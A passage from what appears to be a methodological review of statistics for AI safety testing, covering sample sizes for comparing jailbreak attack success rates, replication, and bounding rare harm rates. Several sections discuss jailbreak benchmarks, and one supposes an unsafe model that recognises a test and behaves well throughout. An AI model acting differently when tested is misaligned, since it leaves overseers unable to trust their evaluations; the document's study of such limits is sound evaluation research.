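A similar problem may affect *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), although it followed good practice by setting its sample size in advance. The study compares chatbots with and without an added safety layer, and its power calculation for McNemar's test required at least 197 risky conversations per model. The target difference was 0.20 on the Cohen's *h* scale, or about ten percentage points for rates near 50%. The required sample size equals 7.85/0.20², rounded up, which is again the formula for a single proportion. For a paired comparison,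 197 conversations are enough only if the results with and without the safety layer have a correlation of at least about 0.5.

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) compared versions of image-based attacks on the same model, using paired tests on all 313 StrongREJECT prompts. They report minimum detectable effects of 6 to 10 percentage points and estimate that reliably detecting a 6-point effect would take 830 paired prompts.

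Pairing helped some comparisons more than others. In one comparison on the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the two versions had ASRs of 19% and 24%, and the reported minimum of 7.5 points implies that pairing cut the required number of prompts by about a third. Pairing barely helped in the same comparison on Gemma-3-4B, because the two versions tended to succeed on different prompts.

Even with pairing, a very small test can detect only large differences. *SudoBench* (2026), which examines whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorisation, uses 45 paired scenarios. Its minimum detectable effect is 18.5 points if the results differ on ten of the scenarios, and 42.4 points if they differ on all 45. Judging a gap therefore requires knowing how often the paired results differ, as well as the size of the gap and the number of prompts. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026),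 a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 on the same number of questions, because the systems compared for the 3.0-point gain disagreed less often.

Asking each question several times can also reduce the minimum detectable effect. In an example from Miller with 198 questions and models whose answers vary quite a lot between attempts, going from one answer per question to ten lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

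A paired test needs each model's result on each prompt. Beyer and colleagues could not run one with OpenAI's o1 scores because they reconstructed those scores from a chart that showed only totals. The tasks given to both models must also be the same in substance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a planned comparison in which one system would have received a modified copy of each code repository and the other the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid even though the tasks had the same names.

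### Many comparisons and early stopping

A test at the 5% level finds a significant difference between two identical models one time in 20. If a team runs 20 independent comparisons of identical models, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Safety papers can easily include this many comparisons. Five attacks on four models give 20 ASRs, and ten models on a leaderboard give 45 pairs.

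The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and can find more differences. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.003, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the threshold is 0.01 for all five. Under Holm's method the second is also significant, because its threshold is 0.0125. A team with dozens of comparisons may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings.

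A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raises *z<sub>α</sub>* from 1.96 to 3.23, so each comparison needs 2.11 times as many prompts. Of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, 11 had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and with the correction, 14 did. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction.

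The correction works only if the team counts every comparison it made, including those it left out of the paper and any additional tests it tried on the same data. One gap in Kotawala's data, 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, had a p-value of 0.049 in one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 in another.

Checking the results repeatedly during a test is another form of multiple comparison. Suppose testers compare two identical models, check the p-value after each fifth of the prompts, and stop as soon as it is below 0.05. Their chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten checks it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of prompts they would be certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

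Researchers can still stop early if they plan for it. The O'Brien-Fleming method sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first, 0.001 at the second, 0.008 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last. The total risk of a false finding stays at 5%, and the final threshold is only slightly stricter than the usual 0.05. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for influences on language models' decisions that the models do not mention, combines this method with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction.

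A leaderboard that keeps adding models has no planned final analysis, so it needs a statistical threshold that remains valid whenever testing stops. In Kotawala's calculation for a benchmark of 12,032 questions, using such a threshold raised the required sample by a factor of 2.15.

### Why significant gaps tend to shrink

Low power makes a test miss real differences and exaggerate the ones it finds. If 1,000 teams each tested the same two models, with true ASRs of 30% and 20%, on 50 new prompts per model, the standard error of the difference would be 8.6 points. A team would need an observed gap of about 17 points to reach significance. The true gap is 10 points, so a team that measured it correctly would find no significant difference.

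If we treat the observed gaps as normally distributed, about 213 of the 1,000 teams would find a significant gap in the right direction, and one would find a significant gap in the wrong direction. Those 213 would report an average gap of 22 points, more than twice the real one. If journals rejected the other results or teams didn't submit them, almost all published gaps would be exaggerated, even though no team had made a mistake.

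Suppose each of the 213 teams repeats its test with 50 new prompts per model. The average gap returns to ten points, and 89% of the teams get a smaller gap than the first time. Only about 21% get another significant result. The table shows how the exaggeration depends on the number of prompts.

| Prompts per model | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 17 points | 22 points |
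| 100 | 38% | 12 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 64% | 8 points | 13 points |
| 400 | 91% | 6 points | 11 points |

The same thing happens when a team tests many defences and reports the best one. If 20 defences all have a true ASR of 30%, and each gets its own 100 prompts, the best will appear to have an ASR of about 21%. A re-test of the winner would give about 30%.

Psychologists have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have. *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) simulates studies that compare two groups of 20 people, where the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations. The statistically significant results average 0.78, nearly four times the true difference. *Replication Studies*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, describes a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had reported significant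 effects. If the published effects were accurate, about 89 of those 97 should have been significant again, but only 35 were.

Jarmak gives an example in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on five tasks, and nearly all of the lead came from a single task. After three runs per configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

Chen and colleagues found a seven-point gap between two attack versions on Gemma-3-4B with one response per prompt (*p* = 0.003). With three responses per prompt, the gap was 1.2 points (*p* = 0.36). Another gap fell from 17 points to seven but remained significant. Chance probably doesn't fully explain that second fall, and some other difference between the two runs may have contributed. Chen and colleagues estimate that two responses to the same prompt get different verdicts only about 10% of the time, which makes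 a ten-point change nearly five times its standard error.

### Comparing a study with its re-test

Suppose a study tests two models on 100 prompts each and finds ASRs of 45% and 30%. The 15-point gap is significant (*p* = 0.03). A second team uses 100 new prompts per model and finds 42% and 34%. This eight-point gap is not significant (*p* = 0.24), and many readers would conclude that the finding failed to replicate.

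The right comparison is between the two gaps. With *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> for the gaps and their standard errors below the line, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{g_1-g_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}}=\frac{15-8}{\sqrt{6.8^2+6.8^2}}\approx 0.7$$

and the p-value is 0.47. The studies are entirely compatible with each other. A weighted average of the two gives a gap of 11.5 points with an interval of 2 to 21 and a p-value of 0.017, so the "failed" replication has actually strengthened the evidence that the first model is more vulnerable. (If the original was published only because it was significant, the average is still somewhat too high.)

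Requiring both studies to be significant is a poor test of replication because studies of a real effect often fail it. Two studies with 80% power each will both be significant only 64% of the time, and two with 21% power each, as in the 50-prompt example, only about 4% of the time. *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (2020) makes the same objection to this criterion, which some software engineering researchers had recommended.

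The formula also works for a single ASR, with two rates in place of two gaps. A paired test is better if the re-test uses the same prompts and the original result for each prompt is public, but it shows only whether the result changed on those prompts.

*Replication Studies* gives one reason why few researchers test the difference, which is that the formula includes the original study's standard error, and nobody can reduce that afterwards. If the original measured an ASR of about 50% on 50 prompts, its standard error is 7.1 points. Even a re-test with unlimited prompts would have 80% power only for differences of 20 points or more. A small original study is therefore hard to contradict, because its own estimate is so imprecise.

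### Why a p-value of 1.0 does not show equality

If two models each comply with six of 20 prompts, the p-value is 1.0, the highest possible value, so the data contain no evidence of a difference. But combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range for the true difference from −27 to +27 percentage points, so one model could be twice as vulnerable as the other. A p-value of 1.0 from 2,000 prompts per model would be much better evidence that the models are similar, but the p-value alone does not distinguish the two cases.

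Some researchers defend such a result by calculating the power of the test for the difference they observed. Jarmak points out that this is circular, since the smaller the observed difference, the lower the calculated power. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%. A useful power calculation starts from a difference that would matter, chosen without looking at the results.

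An equivalence test can provide evidence that two rates are close. A team first sets a margin, for example five percentage points, within which it would treat the models as equally safe. It then tests whether the true difference is above −5 percentage points and whether it is below +5, each at the 5% level, and can claim equivalence if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

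For two models that both have an ASR of 30%, an equivalence test with a five-point margin and 80% power takes about 1,440 prompts per model. With a ten-point margin, it takes about 360. If both models get the same prompts and their results differ on only 10% of them, a paired test with the five-point margin takes about 340.

A developer who picks the margin after seeing the data can make almost any two models "equivalent", so developers must publish the margin beforehand or at least justify it without relying on the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds must be a false alarm. Other safety evaluations could copy this check, which takes little extra work.

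Equivalence tests can also compare an original study with its re-test, but a small original study again limits what they can show. With 50 original prompts and an ASR near 50%, the 90% interval for the difference extends at least 11.6 points to each side however large the re-test is, so researchers cannot show that the two results agree to within ten points. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) therefore advises researchers who want such a test to plan for it when they design the original study.

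### How large a re-test should be

Many replicators calculate their sample size from the published effect as if it were the true effect, which leaves their studies with less power than they planned for. Simonsohn shows that if the original studies had 50% power, replications that aim for 80% in this way have only 51%. In the 50-prompt example above, a team that relied on the average published gap of 22 points would plan for about 57 prompts per model. It would then have 24% power to detect the true ten-point gap, and would need about 290 prompts per model to reach 80%.

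In *Small telescopes* (2015), Simonsohn proposes testing instead whether the effect is large enough for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. The title refers to an analogy from astronomy. If someone reports a new planet seen with a small telescope, and a much larger telescope finds nothing, the first observer probably did not see a planet, even if some faint object might still exist.

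The method tests whether the effect in the re-test is significantly smaller than the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If it is, the original study was too small to provide real evidence for an effect as small as the one in the re-test. If the re-test's effect is neither significantly different from zero nor significantly below the 33% threshold, the re-test is uninformative, and calling it a failed replication would be wrong.

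Simonsohn recommends a re-test 2.5 times as large as the original, which gives about 80% power to reach a clear negative verdict if there is no effect. Under a normal distribution, a study has 33% power to detect an effect 1.52 times its standard error. With 2.5 times the sample, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √2.5, or 1.58, so the same effect is 2.40 times the re-test's standard error. If the true effect is zero, the re-test's estimate will fall at least 1.645 standard errors below that effect in about 78% of cases. The calculation doesn't use the size of the published effect, so publication bias can't distort it.

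For a study with 50 prompts per model and attack success rates near 30%, the 33% mark is a gap of about 14 percentage points, and the rule requires 125 prompts per model in the re-test. A gap of four points or less in that re-test would count against the original result.

Under the rule, the re-test in this example could show that the original study lacked grounds for reporting a gap, but it could not rule out a real gap of five or ten points, which might matter for safety when a developer is choosing between two models. The rule also produces a small re-test when the original was very small. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) recommends the largest feasible sample, unless the cost of more data outweighs its value for a particular decision. Since a single-attempt re-test on a public test set is often cheap, 2.5 times the original is better treated as a minimum,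 and a team that wants to know whether two models differ by five points should calculate the sample needed to detect that difference.

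## How many clean tests it takes to show that a harm is rare

A model that gives no harmful responses in testing can still have a harm rate above zero. The harm rate is the true probability of a harmful response under a given test procedure and scoring rule. About 300 clean tests, meaning tests with no harmful response, are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

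### The rule of three

If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of producing a harmful response, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A model with a harm rate above 3/*n* would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) and restricted it to samples above 30. By this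 rule, a surgeon with no disasters in 50 operations cannot rule out a disaster rate of just under 6%.

Without the approximation, it takes 299 clean tests to bound the harm rate at 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts bounds the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. These bounds are one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

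A good model can easily fail to produce a clean result. With a true harm rate of 0.5%, it would get through 299 prompts without a harmful response only 22% of the time. One harmful response raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so bounding the rate at 1% then takes 473 prompts. Testers can plan for this by deciding in advance to use a larger sample and allow a few failures. They cannot keep drawing 299 fresh prompts until one run is clean, because almost any model would pass eventually.

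Bayesian bounds depend heavily on the prior here because the data contain no harmful responses. A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible again gives about 3/*n*, but the Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives about 1.9/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends basing the prior on what is known about the risk, and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations.

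*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the related objection that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a developer gets 299 clean results in each of five harm categories that are equally common in use. Averaging the five bounds gives 1%, but pooling the 1,495 clean results bounds the average harm rate at 0.2%.

### Weighing two possible harm rates

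The rule of three identifies harm rates too high to fit the data, but it does not measure how much more believable a low rate has become. To measure that, Kaur, who also audited the power of eight test suites, compares two hypotheses: "elevated risk", under which the harm rate is *p<sub>u</sub>*, and "acceptable risk", under which it is a lower rate, *p<sub>s</sub>*. Kaur usually sets *p<sub>s</sub>* to half of *p<sub>u</sub>*, because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

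A clean result has a probability of (1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup> under the first hypothesis and (1 − *p<sub>s</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup> under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_0=\left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of elevated risk after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ<sub>0</sub>. With 520 clean prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.073, so a 50% probability of elevated risk falls to 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because a model with either rate would probably pass.

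To shrink the odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were, the test needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)},\qquad r=\frac{p_s}{p_u}$$

With *r* = 0.5, it takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 to cut them tenfold. AdvBench has enough prompts for both. The 299 clean prompts that bound the rate at 1% cut these odds by a factor of only 4.5, because a model with a 0.5% rate would also be fairly unlikely to pass all 299.

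Turning the formula around gives the lowest harm rate that a test of feasible size can deal with. If testers can afford at most *N* independent prompts, the boundary is approximately

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

Kaur proves that if the harm rate is above the boundary, some number of clean prompts within the test limit reduces the odds to the required fraction, and that if it is below, no number within the limit does, however varied the prompts are. If the limit is 100,000 prompts, the harm rate is compared with one half as high, and the odds must be halved, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or one harmful response in 72,000.

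That figure depends on the settings. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and requiring a hundredfold reduction moves the boundary to about one in 11,000. The limit of 100,000 is also an assumption about budgets. Prasad and Pal collected about 322,000 responses for their study of small models, so responses are probably not the main obstacle; independent prompts are much scarcer. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

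### When one harmful response outweighs a clean result

If exactly one of the *n* responses is harmful, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^{n-1}$$

The table uses Kaur's results for 520 prompts to show how much each outcome multiplies the odds that the higher rate is correct. Factors below 1 favour the lower rate.

| Harm rates compared | Clean result | One harmful response |
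|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 1.995 |

A clean result and a single harmful response are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about ln(1/*r*)/[2*n*(1 − *r*)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. One harmful response moves the odds more than a clean result does when the higher rate is below the crossing rate, and less when it is above. Kaur uses the second case to argue that critics have been too dismissive of safety benchmarks.

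In the first two rows, a single harmful response also supports the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% harm rate would have produced about five. The clean result therefore has no opposing evidence to outweigh. The two outcomes support different hypotheses only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%, so a clean result outweighs opposing evidence from a harmful response only when that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

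If one hypothesis puts the harm rate at twice the other's, a single harmful response changes the odds between them by a factor that levels off at two as the harm becomes very rare. A verified example is much stronger evidence that the model can produce the harmful output at all. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of that evidence with the weakness of a clean result, because the two concern different hypotheses.

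### How strict the threshold should be

The choice of *τ* can come from the costs of being wrong. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and *O*<sub>0</sub> the odds of elevated risk before the test. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most 1/*L*, so

$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts at even odds, needs a *τ* of 0.01. This takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

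The starting odds affect the answer as much as the losses do. If the same regulator began with odds of one to nine, 478 prompts would be enough at the 1% rate, and the formula would require no test at odds of one to 100. A developer who is confident in its model can therefore justify a very small test, which is a good reason to follow Kaur's recommendation to report *L* and *O*<sub>0</sub> next to the result.

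Better tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a campaign by skilled testers finds a harmful response 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If campaigns also found a harmful response in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur made up these rates for illustration. Measuring the rate for unsafe models takes a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and the rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because the testers adapt each message to the last response.

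### Four assumptions behind a clean result

Kaur's theorems assume approximately independent trials. For prompts that come in correlated groups, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, this model raises the number of clean prompts needed for a 1% bound from 299 to about 430. If all ten prompts in a group always received the same verdict, 2,990 would be needed.

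Published results often omit the information needed for this adjustment. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that led to a harmful response (0.3% to 3.1%), but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

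The second assumption is that the test prompts resemble actual use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the messages. If a model fails mainly on requests that the benchmark leaves out, a clean result puts no upper limit on its harm rate in use. But the messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers. Kaur considers collecting real attacks more urgent than building larger benchmarks.

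The scoring rule also has to stay fixed and catch the harmful responses. If a judge never flags a harmless response but detects only a share *s* of harmful ones, the bound on the true harm rate is the ordinary bound divided by *s*. Gao measured values of *s* from 6% to 65% for general-purpose language models. At those values, 299 clean results would bound the harm rate at between 17% and 1.5%, instead of 1%. A stricter judge may flag more responses and bring a category above Kaur's boundary, but it also changes what the testers are counting.

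Finally, the model must not behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would notice the test and behave well throughout. The unsafe model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean result no matter how many prompts of the same kind the testers use, so a clean result can cut the odds of elevated risk at most tenfold.

OpenAI has tried to address the second and fourth assumptions together. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers removed identifying details from real conversations and had a new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations to test four models, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at data from actual use. When the frequency of a type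 of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from difficult prompts. In the simulations, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations.

Even with realistic prompts, the number of tests limits how rare a harm can be shown to be. If none of the 1.3 million conversations, pooled across the models, showed harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would still be one in 430,000, which allows up to about 2,300 harmful responses a day out of a billion. The researchers also found agents that use tools the hardest to simulate, because the agents' behaviour depends on files and services outside the conversation.

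### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Safety engineers worked through the same arithmetic decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

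They also considered reliability growth models, which predict a corrected program's reliability from the times between failures as engineers find and fix faults. For one program, reaching the target meant removing 23 faults, and the last alone would take an estimated 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program runs for another *t* hours after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure is

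$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours of testing, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 50%, so a 50% chance of a billion more clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing first. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If all harm rates were equally plausible beforehand, a model that causes no harm on 520 prompts has about a 50% chance of causing none on the next 520 and a 0.05% chance of causing none on the next million.

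Prior knowledge can fill this gap only if it is already very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, has to believe in that reliability almost from the start. Good development methods, formal proofs and experience with similar products all help, but they found that even the combination did not provide enough confidence. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long failure-free period after each fix. Retraining a language model after a failure raises the same problem, since earlier clean results came from a different version.

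Their conclusions are not a reason to abandon testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that prior testing cannot give a low enough bound for systems such as aircraft electronics, but questions whether software needs to be that reliable.

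Testers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once without waiting for real-time events, which is an advantage over testing flight software. Butler and Finelli allowed for this kind of exception, calculating that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month in use, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A widely used chatbot, by contrast, handles so many requests that even a tiny harm rate leads to frequent harm.

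*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars, with miles in place of prompts. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this.

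Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Measuring a language model's harm rate of one in 10,000 that precisely would also require about 96 events, which takes about 960,000 prompts. More frequent problems are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes. Similarly, Kaur found that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms.

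### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A clean result doesn't show how close a prompt came to eliciting the harmful behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this as each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. They extrapolated from the highest values to larger numbers of prompts, whereas Feng and colleagues' SABER extrapolates to more attempts on the same prompts.

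Each elicitation probability *p* first becomes a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* is nearly a straight line in the upper tail:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. The highest score among *n* prompts falls where *S* is about 1/*n*, so they extend the line to that point and convert the score back into a probability.

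Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 elicits the harm once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 10,000. Those rates are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would elicit the harm about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. Yet a small test with one attempt per prompt would almost certainly have been clean.

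To test the method, researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

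The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

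Kaur's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such forecasts, because it applies to counts of harmful responses. But the forecasts depend on the tail continuing in a straight line beyond the data, and ten points are few for fitting that line. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. They also assumed that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

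Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, directly estimated the probability of any harmful response instead of using a fixed sentence. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that complies much more often, and weighted each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If 50 of 500 sampled responses are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. This technique, importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

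Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the result. For one request, they estimated the probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 at about one in a million, but for one of 25 rewordings it was 19%. They therefore recommend estimating risk over many wordings. They used 30% of 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The rewordings were apparently split at random. If so, nearly every underlying request appeared in both parts, and the experiment provides little evidence about entirely new requests.

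False alarms by the judge also limit these estimates. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked each one once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Checking that a judge's false-alarm rate is well below one in 10,000 would require tens of thousands of human labels.

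*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's weights. The method selects the most extreme responses in a set, for example the top tenth, generates new prompts similar to the ones that produced them, and repeats. If a behaviour takes four steps to reach, its probability is about 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but Eshra and colleagues applied it to excessively long and repetitive responses, which a computer can score without a judge. They also used artificial strings of word fragments as prompts, and they caution against reading the probabilities as rates in actual use.

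Estimates this small are also hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>, for which ordinary sampling takes too much compute. It proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimation methods. The rule can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and it gives a finite penalty when a method wrongly estimates the risk as exactly zero.

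## Minimum sample sizes that have been proposed

Few researchers check whether the differences they report could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Small samples are common in jailbreak research too. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, surveyed 37 jailbreak papers that were highly cited or had appeared at leading conferences. At least nine of the papers used a subset of AdvBench with 50 to 100 requests, and seven of those subsets had exactly 50. (Three of the nine papers added requests from elsewhere.)

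Some researchers have proposed minimum numbers of attempts, prompts or human labels. Official guidance mostly leaves the number to the evaluator.

### Three attempts per prompt

Larsen recommends at least three attempts per prompt, based on tests on Llama 3.1 8B in which the majority label of three responses matched the majority label of all 20 for 95.1% of the prompts. The October 2026 version of the paper also sets a stricter target of more than 97% agreement, which requires one attempt at a temperature of zero, three at 0.3, and ten if the responses come from several temperatures. The paper's conclusion still recommends at least three.

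At higher temperatures, the data don't establish how many attempts the stricter target requires. Three are too few, since they reach 96.0% agreement at a temperature of 0.7 and 94.8% at 1.0. Larsen says all five are needed, but agreement is measured against the majority of those same five responses, so five attempts score 100% by definition. The right number could be five or well above it.

The single attempt at a temperature of zero may also not be enough for other models. At that temperature, labels changed on more than twice as many prompts for Qwen 3 8B as for Llama 3.1 8B.

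Larsen's rule is meant for deciding how a model responds to each prompt, and it sets no minimum number of prompts. A test with ten prompts and three attempts at each would satisfy it. Extra attempts also add little precision to the estimate of the overall attack success rate (ASR). With the variances from Kaya's Llama data, going from one to three attempts on each of 500 prompts would reduce the standard error only from 2.1 to 1.7 percentage points, while tripling the number of responses.

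### Two hundred prompts

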